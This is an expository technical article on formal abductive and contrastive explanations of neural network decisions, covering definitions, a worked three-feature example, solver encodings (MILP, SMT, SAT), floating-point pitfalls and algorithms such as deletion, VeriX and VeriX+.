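# Formal abductive and contrastive explanations of neural network decisions

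## What does a formal explanation of a network's decision guarantee?

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features with a proof. A feature is one entry of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, an applicant's income or the result of a blood test. One kind, the abductive explanation, answers "why this class?". If the features in it keep their values, the network returns the same class whatever values the other features take. The other kind, the contrastive explanation, answers "why not some other class?". Changing the features in it while keeping all others fixed can produce a different class, but changing only some of them cannot. Researchers call the field formal, logic-based or verified explainability. Its tools come from automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to prove or refute logical statements.

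The most widely used explanation methods score or select features using gradients, sampling, or a simpler model fitted around the input, and their explanations come without a proof. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the formal approach, Marques-Silva (2022) mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. An applicant given this explanation for a refusal learns nothing that distinguishes the refusal from an approval. An abductive explanation cannot fit both outcomes, because by definition every allowed input that matches it gets the same class.

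### Classifiers, allowed regions and verifiers

The networks considered here are classifiers, which map an input to one of a fixed number of classes. The input's feature values pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and then usually applies a simple non-linear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score (or logit) for each class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score. With two classes, the network can instead produce just the difference between the two scores, whose sign determines the class.

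A network with three features and three ReLU units is small enough to check by hand. Each of the features x1, x2 and x3 can take any value from 0 to 1, and the score is

g = 2·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 + x3) − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 2.4

The class is "yes" when g is positive and "no" otherwise. Since no feature is ever negative, the first two units simply pass on x1 and x2 + x3. The third unit stays at zero until x2 + x3 exceeds 1, and from there on it subtracts the excess. On these inputs the formula therefore shrinks to

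g = 2·x1 + min(x2 + x3, 1) − 2.4

Feature 2 or feature 3 alone, at full value, adds as much to the score as both do together. At the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 2 + 1 − 2.4 = 0.6, so the class is "yes".

A proof about this decision must state the set of inputs over which its guarantee holds, called the allowed region. This region can be the whole input domain or only a neighbourhood of the given input, in which each feature may change by at most a radius ε. The example uses the whole domain, which is the cube of all triples of numbers between 0 and 1. Fixing a feature means holding it at its value in the given input, and freeing it means letting it take any value in the allowed region.

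The cube contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check them one by one. Instead, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a property of the network holds for every input in a region. For explanations, the property is that the class stays the same. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it has proved that the class never changes, −1 if it has found a counterexample, and 0 if it has done neither. A counterexample is an allowed input that agrees with the given one on all fixed features but receives another class.

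A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true. It is complete if it never returns 0, so that every run ends with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness is enough to guarantee that a set of features suffices for the decision, but not that every feature in the set is needed, because an output of 0 leaves open whether the network would have kept its class without a given feature. Complete verification is NP-hard, which in practice means that exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. De Palma and colleagues point out that modern verifiers routinely run with a time limit and lose completeness when it expires.

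### Which features suffice, and which can flip the decision

Write v for the given input, κ(v) for its class, R for the allowed region and S for a set of features. The basic notion is the sufficient set, which many papers call a weak abductive explanation:

S is sufficient if, for every x in R: whenever xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, κ(x) = κ(v).

The set of all features always passes this test, since fixing everything leaves only v itself. That makes it useless as an explanation, and so the definition of an abductive explanation adds a condition that removes the padding:

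S is an abductive explanation if S is sufficient and, for every feature t in S, the set S without t is not sufficient.

The condition only has to cover the subsets of S that lack a single feature, because, as Marques-Silva explains, sufficiency is monotone. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since fixing more features only shrinks the collection of inputs that the proof has to cover. If any smaller subset of S were sufficient, then removing a feature t outside that subset from S would leave a set that contains the subset and is therefore also sufficient. Testing single removals would therefore show that S is not minimal. For a set of 20 features, this takes 20 tests instead of 1,048,575.

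Every decision has at least one abductive explanation, since one can start from the full set and drop features until no more can go. Many decisions have several, of different sizes. A smallest abductive explanation is one that no other sufficient set undercuts:

S is a smallest abductive explanation if S is sufficient and |S| ≤ |S′| for every sufficient set S′.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes an admissions classifier that illustrates the difference between the two definitions. It admits or rejects university applicants using four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grade average. When all four are positive, the applicant is admitted, and this decision has three abductive explanations. Work experience and grades are enough to guarantee admission. So are work experience, first-time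 application and exam, and so are first-time application, exam and grades. Removing any feature from any of these explanations would lose the guarantee, but only the first explanation has the fewest features possible.

Contrastive explanations turn the question round. They concern a set C of features that one frees while fixing all the others:

Changing the features in C can flip the decision if some input x in R matches v on every feature outside C and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

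C is a contrastive explanation if C can flip the decision and, for every feature t in C, the set C without t cannot.

Testing the removal of one feature at a time is also enough to check that a contrastive explanation is minimal, because freeing more features allows every change that freeing fewer of them does. If the class is the same throughout the allowed region, no contrastive explanation exists, and the only abductive explanation is the empty set.

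For the example network at (1, 1, 1), all of this takes eight short calculations, one for each set of fixed features. The score never falls when a feature rises, so it is lowest when every freed feature is 0. If that lowest score is positive, the fixed features are sufficient; otherwise, the freed features can flip the decision.

| Fixed | Freed | Lowest g | Reached, for example, at | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
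| none | 1, 2, 3 | −2.4 | (0, 0, 0) | can flip |
| 1 | 2, 3 | −0.4 | (1, 0, 0) | can flip |
| 2 | 1, 3 | −1.4 | (0, 1, 0) | can flip |
| 3 | 1, 2 | −1.4 | (0, 0, 1) | can flip |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 0.6 | (1, 1, 0) | guaranteed |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 0.6 | (1, 0, 1) | guaranteed |
| 2, 3 | 1 | −1.4 | (0, 1, 1) | can flip |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 0.6 | (1, 1, 1) | guaranteed |

Three sets of fixed features guarantee the "yes": {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The full set is sufficient but is not an abductive explanation, because feature 2 or feature 3 can be removed without losing the guarantee. Neither feature can be removed from {1, 2}, because the score can drop to −1.4 with only feature 2 fixed and to −0.4 with only feature 1 fixed. Neither feature can be removed from {1, 3} either. The abductive explanations are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and both are smallest because each has two features.

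The column of freed features gives the contrastive explanations. Freeing feature 1 alone can flip the decision, so {1} is one. Freeing only feature 2 or only feature 3 cannot, because the other stays at 1 and keeps the score at 0.6. Freeing both can flip the decision, so {2, 3} is the other contrastive explanation. Every other set that can flip the decision contains feature 1 and at least one feature that doesn't need to be freed.

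Showing that {1, 2} is an abductive explanation requires a proof over infinitely many inputs that no value of x3 changes the class. It also requires two counterexamples, such as (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), to show that neither feature can be dropped. Showing that {2, 3} is a contrastive explanation requires one counterexample, (1, 0, 0), and two proofs that changing either feature alone cannot flip the decision.

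A contrastive explanation therefore guarantees only that some change to the listed features, with the others held fixed, changes the class. In the example network, with the other two features at 1, lowering x1 from 1 to 0.8 leaves the class at "yes" with a score of 0.2, and the class becomes "no" only when x1 is 0.7 or less. The set {1} does not specify this threshold. An abductive explanation is similarly limited because it applies only to inputs in which the listed features keep exactly their given values. One that includes feature 1 guarantees nothing about inputs with x1 = 0.99.

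### Loose names in the literature

Strictly, a sufficient set of features is "minimal" if no feature can be removed without making it insufficient, and "minimum" if no sufficient set has fewer features. Papers do not consistently distinguish the two. Shih and colleagues introduce the PI-explanation (PI for prime implicant) as the smallest subset of features that makes the rest irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no feature can be removed, and they remark that PI-explanations of one decision may differ in length. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, use "PI-explanation" for the minimum version. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, write "minimal/minimum" without choosing between them.

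An explanation from which no feature can be removed is not always the smallest one. Bassan and Katz show this with a small network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and explain its decision at (1, 1, 1). The first two features together form an abductive explanation, and neither can be removed. The third feature is sufficient on its own. "Minimal" can refer to either property in this literature, so a reader has to check the formula to know which one is meant. An abductive explanation is also called a "sufficient reason" or AXp, and a contrastive explanation is abbreviated CXp.

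### From prime implicants to neural networks

The idea is older than machine learning. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a function is a combination of variable values that forces the function to be true. An implicant is prime if removing any one of its values means the rest no longer force the function to be true. In the 1950s, Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey used prime implicants to find the shortest formula for a given function. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) traces their later use in simplifying electrical circuits, diagnosing faulty systems, and finding the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail.

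A prime implicant is defined for the function as a whole. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, describe an abductive explanation as a prime implicant that is also true of the given input. For example, a one-unit network in Marques-Silva's survey takes two features with values 0 or 1 and returns class 1 when max(x1 + x2 − 0.5, 0) is positive, which amounts to "x1 or x2". The function has two prime implicants, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. For the input (1, 0), only x1 = 1 is true, so the feature set {1} is the only abductive explanation.

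An abductive explanation gives a rule that applies beyond the input it was derived from. In the three-feature network, {1, 2} means "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then yes", which covers (1, 1, 0.3) as well as (1, 1, 1). Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls such explanations localized because they are computed for a particular input but hold globally. When the allowed region is only a neighbourhood, the rule holds only there.

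Two teams independently applied prime implicants to classifiers within months of each other. Shih and colleagues worked on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. Their method translates the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one feature and each path from the top ends in "yes" or "no". The diagram makes exactly the same decisions as the classifier, and the method computes the prime implicants from it. For example, a classifier that predicts a US Congress member's party from 16 votes became a diagram with 630 nodes. The method's weakness is the translation, which is NP-hard and can produce a diagram exponentially larger than the classifier.

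*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks without the translation. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the observation is the network's decision, the candidate hypotheses are the feature values of the given input, and the background theory is the network itself, written as a set of constraints. An explanation is a set of these feature values that, given the constraints, implies the decision. The method uses a general-purpose solver as an oracle, which means it queries the solver without regard to how the solver works inside. Each query combines the fixed feature values, the network's constraints and the requirement that the class be different. If the solver proves that nothing satisfies all three, the fixed features are sufficient for the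 decision. Marques-Silva confirms in his 2026 paper that the two teams' definitions are equivalent.

Formal contrastive explanations followed two years later. Researchers studying how people explain things had already observed that people who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other event. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a definition that the same solvers could handle.

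The networks in the first experiments, in 2018, had only one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, an explanation took about 53 seconds on average and kept about 64 per cent of the pixels. Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement since then for neural networks when the guarantee covers the whole input domain, and describes a shift towards guarantees that hold within some distance of the given input. De Palma and colleagues reach networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units with this narrower kind of guarantee, using a definition that allows for features their verifier could not settle.

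### The model's behaviour and the truth of its answer

The definitions refer to the input v and the class κ(v) that the network computes for it, but not to the correct class. If κ(v) is a mistake, its abductive explanations are therefore as rigorous as those of a correct decision. The party classifier of Shih and colleagues was right on 91 per cent of the records, and each explanation for the other 9 per cent gives a provably sufficient reason for the wrong party. Their admissions classifier rejects a first-time applicant who has work experience but a poor exam result and poor grades, and the explanation is that the exam result and grades suffice for the rejection. This is a fact about the classifier, and no solver query can determine whether the applicant would have done well at university.

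The congressional votes data also allow a direct comparison of explanations across models. For one Republican's record, the Bayesian classifier's decision has 30 abductive explanations, and the two shortest contain 9 of the 16 votes. In the 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks separately on the same data and computed one abductive explanation for each network's decision on the same record. The four explanations contained between 3 and 5 votes, and all were different. Some of this variation could occur with a single network, because one decision can have many abductive explanations and the method returned only one. But random choices in training can also make the four networks compute different functions, as the paper notes, and a set of votes that is sufficient for the decision under one function may not be sufficient under another.

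The paper suggests that the shorter explanations may reflect better generalisation by neural networks, but one record is weak evidence for that. A short explanation shows that a few votes determine the model's output, and a model can rely on a few votes for bad reasons as well as good ones. The comparison does show that a proof about one network guarantees nothing about its replacement, even one trained on the same data, so the solver has to be run again after retraining.

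The guarantee also holds only if the software that computes the explanation works as intended. Marques-Silva cites work that found bugs in publicly available formal explainers, along with a few attempts to certify such programs, and concludes that the formal guarantees matter only if someone can check the implementation.

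## How does a solver prove that a set of features suffices?

A solver proves that a set of features suffices by showing that no counterexample exists. Its query combines the fixed feature values, the limits of the allowed region, the network's equations and the condition that the network predicts a different class.

The given input always satisfies the first three parts of the query. If the query has no solution, the cause must therefore be the demand for another class, not an unrelated contradiction. Fischetti and Jo (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* that the network's equations never contradict each other, because every input determines exactly one set of unit outputs, the ones the network itself would compute.

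With two classes, that demand is a single inequality, which in the example network is g ≤ 0. With more classes, the solver has to rule out every rival. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) requires the highest rival score to exceed the original class's score, and drops any rival whose score is provably never the highest. Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the query can omit this layer because it does not change which class is highest.

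### One ReLU as linear constraints

Everything in the query is linear except the ReLUs. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and one 0/1 variable per ReLU is enough to bring a network into this form. Write a for the weighted sum that enters the unit, constant included, and p for its output. Fischetti and Jo's encoding is:

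a = p − s, with p ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1, then p ≤ 0

if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

z is 0 or 1

The variables p and s hold the positive and negative parts of a. The first line alone does not determine their values, since a = 2 could mean p = 2 and s = 0, or p = 5 and s = 3. The variable z forces either p or s to be zero. When z = 1, the unit is inactive and returns 0; when z = 0, it is active and returns a. The two "if" lines are indicator constraints, which modern MILP solvers accept directly.

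In the example network, the first two ReLUs never receive a negative number, so they need no z. The third receives x2 + x3 − 1. Its constraint is x2 + x3 − 1 = p − s, and the score becomes

g = 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − p − 2.4

With x1 and x2 fixed at 1, the solver searches for an input where g ≤ 0. If the third unit is active, p equals x3, the two cancel, and g is 0.6 for every x3. If the unit is inactive, p is 0 and x3 can only be 0, so g is again 0.6. The query therefore has no solution, and {1, 2} is sufficient. With only x1 fixed, g is still 0.6 in the active case, but in the inactive case g = x2 + x3 − 0.4, which falls to −0.4 at (1, 0, 0). The solver returns that input as a counterexample, so {1} is not sufficient.

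Many encodings replace the indicator constraints with "big-M" inequalities:

p ≤ M⁺·(1 − z) and s ≤ M⁻·z

Unlike the indicator form, the big-M inequalities require the user to supply finite numbers M⁻ and M⁺ such that a always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If these bounds are too small, they exclude inputs the network can receive, and a proof may be false. If they are too large, the encoding is still correct but the search is slower. Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints to avoid computing good bounds, but solvers may convert these constraints into big-M inequalities internally, so the problem does not entirely disappear. Big-M remains the most widely used formulation for ReLUs, according to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025).

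### Splitting a unit into its two cases

The size of M matters because MILP solvers search by branch-and-bound. The solver first relaxes the problem by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which is easy to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum of g. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the solver splits the problem into the cases z = 0 and z = 1 and bounds each separately.

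Suppose the query fixes x1 and x2, and M⁺ and M⁻ are both 10. The relaxation then allows z = 0.5, p = 5 and s = 5 at x3 = 0, which gives g = −4.4. No real input produces that score, but the solver can rule it out only by splitting the unit and finding 0.6 on both sides. If M⁺ and M⁻ are both 1, the true limits of x2 + x3 − 1 over the whole cube, the relaxation's minimum is 0.1 and no split is necessary. Fixing x2 at 1 also means the unit's input cannot be negative, so the unit is always active and needs no z. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) similarly notes that the strength of a big-M encoding depends heavily on its coefficients.

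Tight limits on each unit make a large difference on real networks. Fischetti and Jo computed such limits layer by layer before solving the main problem. The share of problems solved within 300 seconds rose from 24 to 98 per cent for a network with 54 hidden units, and from 7 to 67 per cent for one with 70. Tjeng and colleagues exploited units that provably stay active or inactive throughout the allowed region, and could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. This depended on the region being a small neighbourhood. When they computed the limits over the whole input domain, the average time per image for one handwritten-digit network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. They had trained that network to resist small changes, which tends to make such proofs easier. The slowdown suggests that explanation queries get harder as more features can take more values.

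Specialised verifiers use the same scheme with a different bounding step. In the branch-and-bound procedure described by De Palma and colleagues, the verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems. For each one, it searches for a counterexample, then computes a lower bound on the gap between the original class's score and the nearest rival's, usually by bound propagation, a quick layer-by-layer calculation. If the bound is not positive, the verifier splits one ReLU into its two linear cases and adds both to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. The verifier could instead split the range of an input feature, but splitting ReLUs works better when there are many features. Either way, the worst case is very slow, because n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states.

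### The same query in an SMT solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches through true-or-false choices and uses a second procedure to check whether they are consistent in some theory, here arithmetic with real numbers. The simplest way to encode a network is to state each ReLU as "either active or inactive" and let the solver try the combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found this practical only for very small networks, so in *Reluplex* they built the ReLU into the arithmetic procedure instead.

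Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that moves from one candidate assignment to the next, repairing variables that are out of bounds. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations as it goes and splits a unit only when repeated repairs fail.

Splitting is sometimes unavoidable, as in the query for {1, 2}. Let b be the third unit's input and f its output. With x1 = x2 = 1, b equals x3 and the score is 0.6 + b − f, so g ≤ 0 requires f to exceed b by at least 0.6. The assignment b = 0, f = 0.6 satisfies all the linear constraints but violates the ReLU constraint. Raising b to 0.6 to match f forces f up to 1.2, and lowering f to 0 breaks the inequality. Splitting creates two cases, an active unit with f = b and an inactive one with f = 0,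 and in neither can f exceed b by 0.6.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, at a time when dedicated tools handled 10 to 20 hidden units. MILP soon overtook Reluplex on some tasks. Tjeng and colleagues reported that it found the smallest input change that alters the predicted class 100 to 1,000 times faster, and the 2018 experiments on explanations also favoured MILP. Each approach has since adopted techniques from the other. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Reluplex's successor, which no longer runs the original procedure by default. It minimises the total amount by which the ReLU constraints are violated and splits the unit with the largest influence on that total. It can also pass the whole query to a commercial MILP solver, because each approach succeeds on problems where the other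 is slow. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes branch-and-bound with adjustable linear bounds as the most effective approach to verification in general.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "no solution" is harder to trust because a bug in the solver could also produce it. Marabou can therefore write out a certificate, a tree with one node for each case it examined. Each final case comes with multipliers that combine the linear constraints into one that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy. In the active case above, substituting f = b into 0.6 + b − f ≤ 0 leaves 0.6 ≤ 0. A separate checker goes through the tree to verify the certificate. In the 2024 version, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features, and not with parallel solving.

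### Binarized networks and SAT

Some networks need no real-number arithmetic. In a binarized network, the weights and the values passed between units are all +1 or −1. A unit's weighted sum then depends only on how many inputs agree in sign with their weights, so the unit switches on when that count reaches a threshold. This condition can be written as clauses, statements of the form "at least one of these is true", which SAT solvers take as input. Suppose a unit o switches on when at least two of its three inputs a, b and c agree with their weights. Three clauses encode the rule that any two agreements switch it on, and the first is "not a, or not b, or o". Three more encode the rule that any two disagreements switch it off.

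Listing every combination this way quickly becomes unmanageable for units with many inputs, so encoders add auxiliary variables that hold a running count, which keeps the number of clauses moderate. The explanation query combines the clauses for all the units, the fixed features as single-variable clauses, and a statement that the class differs from the original prediction.

### Compiling the classifier once

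All these methods have to solve a new hard problem for each set of features. Shih and colleagues avoid this for Bayesian networks by translating the classifier once into a decision diagram. Weijia Shi and colleagues extended the approach to binary neural networks in 2020.

If the example network accepted only the values 0 and 1, its diagram would have three nodes. The first tests x1 and goes to "no" if it is 0 and to the second node if it is 1. The second tests x2 and goes to "yes" if it is 1 and to the third node if it is 0. The third tests x3 and goes to "yes" if it is 1. To check whether {1, 3} suffices at (1, 1, 1), we follow the given value at the nodes for x1 and x3 and both branches at the node for x2. Every route ends in "yes", so {1, 3} suffices. This check visits each node at most once, so its running time grows at most in proportion to the diagram's size.

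Building the diagram is the hard part, and the result can be enormous. After testing some of the features, the diagram needs a separate node for every distinct situation that could still affect the outcome. For a unit that only counts, k tested features leave at most k + 1 situations, but unequal weights can leave far more. For example, a single unit with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on can compare two ten-digit binary numbers. If the diagram tests all the digits of the first number before any of the second, it has to distinguish 1,024 possibilities halfway through. Alternating between the two numbers, starting with their highest digits, keeps the diagram small. A good order therefore helps, but for some functions every order produces a large diagram, and a network combines many units that may each have a different best order.

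### Exact arithmetic and deployed software

The proof applies to the solver's encoding of the network, which normally uses real numbers and exact sums. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and are rounded after each operation, so even the order of addition can change the result. Manino and colleagues warn that these differences can invalidate many proofs about networks.

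Suppose, for instance, that the software in the example adds 100,000,000 to the score and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the score stays at 0.6. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the addition rounds away the 0.6. The final score is then 0, and the network answers "no" where the proof guarantees "yes".

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tried this kind of manipulation on real networks. The certifier he attacked bounds how fast the scores can change as the input moves, instead of using MILP or SMT. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search starting from ordinary test images found none. He then added large constants to the last hidden layer of the digit network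 and cancelled them in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 images certified at the standard radius had a counterexample.

Rounding is thus a minor risk for an honestly trained network whose proofs have a wide margin, but a serious one if an attacker supplies the weights. Abductive explanations may have less margin than most proofs, because they free every feature that the guarantee allows. A solver that minimises g, rather than stopping at "no solution", shows how large the margin is. In the example the margin is 0.6, far larger than any rounding error in the original formula.

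Closing the gap completely requires a bound on the rounding error. Murray's certifier accepts an input only if the score margin also covers the largest deviation rounding could cause anywhere in the region, so it certifies fewer inputs. Another option is to verify the program code with its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 per cent and wrong ones on 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

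## How is a minimal sufficient set of features found?

The simplest method starts with every feature fixed at its given value and tries to free them one at a time. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the decision still holds for every allowed input when that feature and those already freed can vary. If the verifier proves that it does, the feature stays free. If it finds a counterexample, the feature stays fixed. This deletion algorithm needs one query per feature. It derives from a 1991 method by John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks for finding a minimal contradictory set of constraints in a linear program. The two problems are closely related because fixed features are sufficient exactly when they contradict the requirement that the network choose another class.

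In the example network at (1, 1, 1), with the traversal order 1, 2, 3, the run looks like this:

| Feature tested | Features left fixed | Lowest g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | −1.4 | 1 stays fixed |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.6 | 2 becomes free |
| 3 | 1 | −0.4 | 3 stays fixed |

The result is {1, 3}. In the order 1, 3, 2, the algorithm tests feature 3 while feature 2 is still fixed, so feature 3 becomes free. Feature 2 then has to stay fixed, and the result is {1, 2}.

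The final set is sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only with a proof that covers everything it has freed so far. The set is also minimal, even though the algorithm tests each feature only once, usually when more features are fixed than at the end. To see why, consider any feature t in the final set S. When the algorithm tested t, the set F of fixed features contained all of S, and F without t was not sufficient. If S without t were sufficient, F without t would be too, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. This contradicts the test, so no feature can be removed from S without making it insufficient. In the trace above, the counterexample (0, 1, 1) ruled out freeing feature 1 while features 2 and 3 were fixed, and it still does after feature 2 becomes free.

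This proof assumes a complete verifier. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the algorithm has to keep that feature fixed, even if it isn't needed.

### The first experiments

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features each, including ones on breast cancer, heart disease and congressional votes. They used the small single-hidden-layer networks described earlier, and the guarantee covered the whole input domain. Computing an explanation with a MILP solver usually took a fraction of a second. Explanations kept 60.5 per cent of the features on average, ranging from 28.5 per cent for the votes dataset to 86.7 per cent for a dataset on glass. In nine of the twelve datasets, the explanation of at least one record contained every feature, so it gave a user no information beyond the record itself.

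Images were much harder to explain than tabular data. The digit explanations mentioned earlier took about 53 seconds each with MILP, for networks that only had to distinguish two MNIST digits, such as 1 and 3. No SMT solver the researchers tried produced an explanation within an hour. On the tabular data, the difference between the solvers was smaller, and the best SMT solver was slightly faster than MILP on two datasets.

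The pixel experiments also showed how much the traversal order matters. The algorithm worked from the top left corner of the image to the bottom right. It freed the top part of the digit and kept the bottom part, because by the time it reached the bottom it could free few more pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained different explanations for the same images by testing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones first. All these explanations are equally correct, but the one from the top-left order gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

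### Choosing the traversal order

The order can also change the size of the result. In the small network by Bassan and Katz described earlier, features 1 and 2 suffice together and feature 3 suffices alone. The algorithm ends with {1, 2} if it tests feature 3 first, because it then frees that feature, and with {3} if it tests feature 3 last. A good order therefore starts with the features that matter least, and several heuristics estimate which those are.

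*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) changes one feature at a time, either by setting it to zero or by reversing it (a white pixel becomes black). It measures how far the network's confidence in its predicted class drops, and tests the features with the smallest drop first. In the example network, reversing x1 lowers the score by 2, while reversing x2 or x3 alone leaves it unchanged. The features are then tested in the order 2, 3, 1, which gives the sufficient set {1, 3}. The heuristic correctly places feature 1 last, but it ranks features 2 and 3 equally even though one of them has to stay. No measure that changes one feature at a time can detect that the two can replace each other.

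VeriX guarantees the decision only within a radius of the given input. For digits, Wu and colleagues used a radius of 5 per cent of the brightness range and a network with two hidden layers of 10 units. The sensitivity order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order, but took 175 seconds instead of 157. For photographs of traffic signs, they used a radius of 0.5 per cent and a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. There, the sensitivity order reduced the explanation size only from 384 to 357 pixels. These sizes are not comparable with those from 2018, because a guarantee over a small neighbourhood lets the algorithm free more pixels than one over the whole domain.

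The complete verifier reduced explanation size more for digits than for signs. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with bound propagation alone, the average digit explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. Sign explanations grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, because bound propagation was usually enough at the much smaller radius used for signs. Bound propagation was also fast enough to explain a sign classifier with 106,416 ReLUs in about two and a half hours per image, though the explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal.

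The same method works for networks that output a number instead of a class. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that helps an aircraft stay on the taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using a picture from a camera on the right wing, cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels. Here, a set of pixels is sufficient if the estimate moves by no more than a chosen tolerance while those pixels stay fixed. With a radius of 5 per cent, the explanations mostly followed the centreline and the more distant line at the side. They also included a patch of bare ground at the bottom of the picture, presumably because the estimate also depends on there being no line there.

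The proof does not support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest disturbances, such as a change of brightness with the weather, would not compromise taxiing. It allows changes only to the pixels outside the explanation, but a change in the weather would also alter the pixels on the line. To cover that, the verifier would have to prove that the estimate stays within the tolerance when every pixel can change.

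*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, VeriX+, which takes the radius into account when ordering the features. For each feature, it uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that feature varies within the radius. It then tests the features with the highest lower bounds first.

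The bounds can be loose without making the explanation wrong. When only x2 varies over its whole range in the example network, the second unit's output lies between 1 and 2 and the third unit's between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the crudest kind of bound propagation, takes the worst value of each separately and gives a lower bound of 2 + 1 − 1 − 2.4 = −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.6. For x1 the lower bound is −1.4, so feature 1 still comes last. A loose bound can lead to a poor order and a larger explanation, but the verifier still has to prove that the remaining features are sufficient.

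### Testing many features at once

A better order does not reduce the number of queries. With one query per pixel, VeriX took more than three and a half hours on average to explain a traffic sign for its slowest convolutional network at a radius of 3 per cent. Many of these queries are unnecessary. If the next 100 features in the order can all be freed, a single query that frees them together can prove it. That query is no harder than the last of the 100 individual queries, because the same features are free in both.

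VeriX+ uses this in a binary search. It splits the list of untested features in half and tries to free the first half in one query. If that succeeds, it tries the second half. Whenever a half fails, the algorithm splits it again, down to single features if necessary. With a complete verifier, the explanation is the same as with one query per feature, since the order has not changed. If every feature can be freed, two queries are enough. If none can, a 784-pixel image takes 1,295 queries instead of 784, by the recurrence that Wu and colleagues prove.

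Bassan and Katz use repeated binary searches to find the features that have to stay, one at a time. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on guarantees within a radius, does the same. Each search takes about ten queries for a 784-pixel image, so the approach saves queries only if fewer than roughly one pixel in ten has to stay. VeriX's digit explanations are well above that share. According to Wu and colleagues, the search by Izza and colleagues also restarts from the beginning each time and always needed more queries than there were features.

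Izza and colleagues also test features in parallel, with several processors checking different features against the same fixed set. Every counterexample remains valid, because freeing more features never makes an insufficient set sufficient. But two proofs may conflict, because features that can be freed separately cannot always be freed together. At (1, 1, 1), one processor could prove that feature 2 can be freed and another that feature 3 can, but freeing both would lose the guarantee. The algorithm can accept one of the two proofs and then has to test the other feature again.

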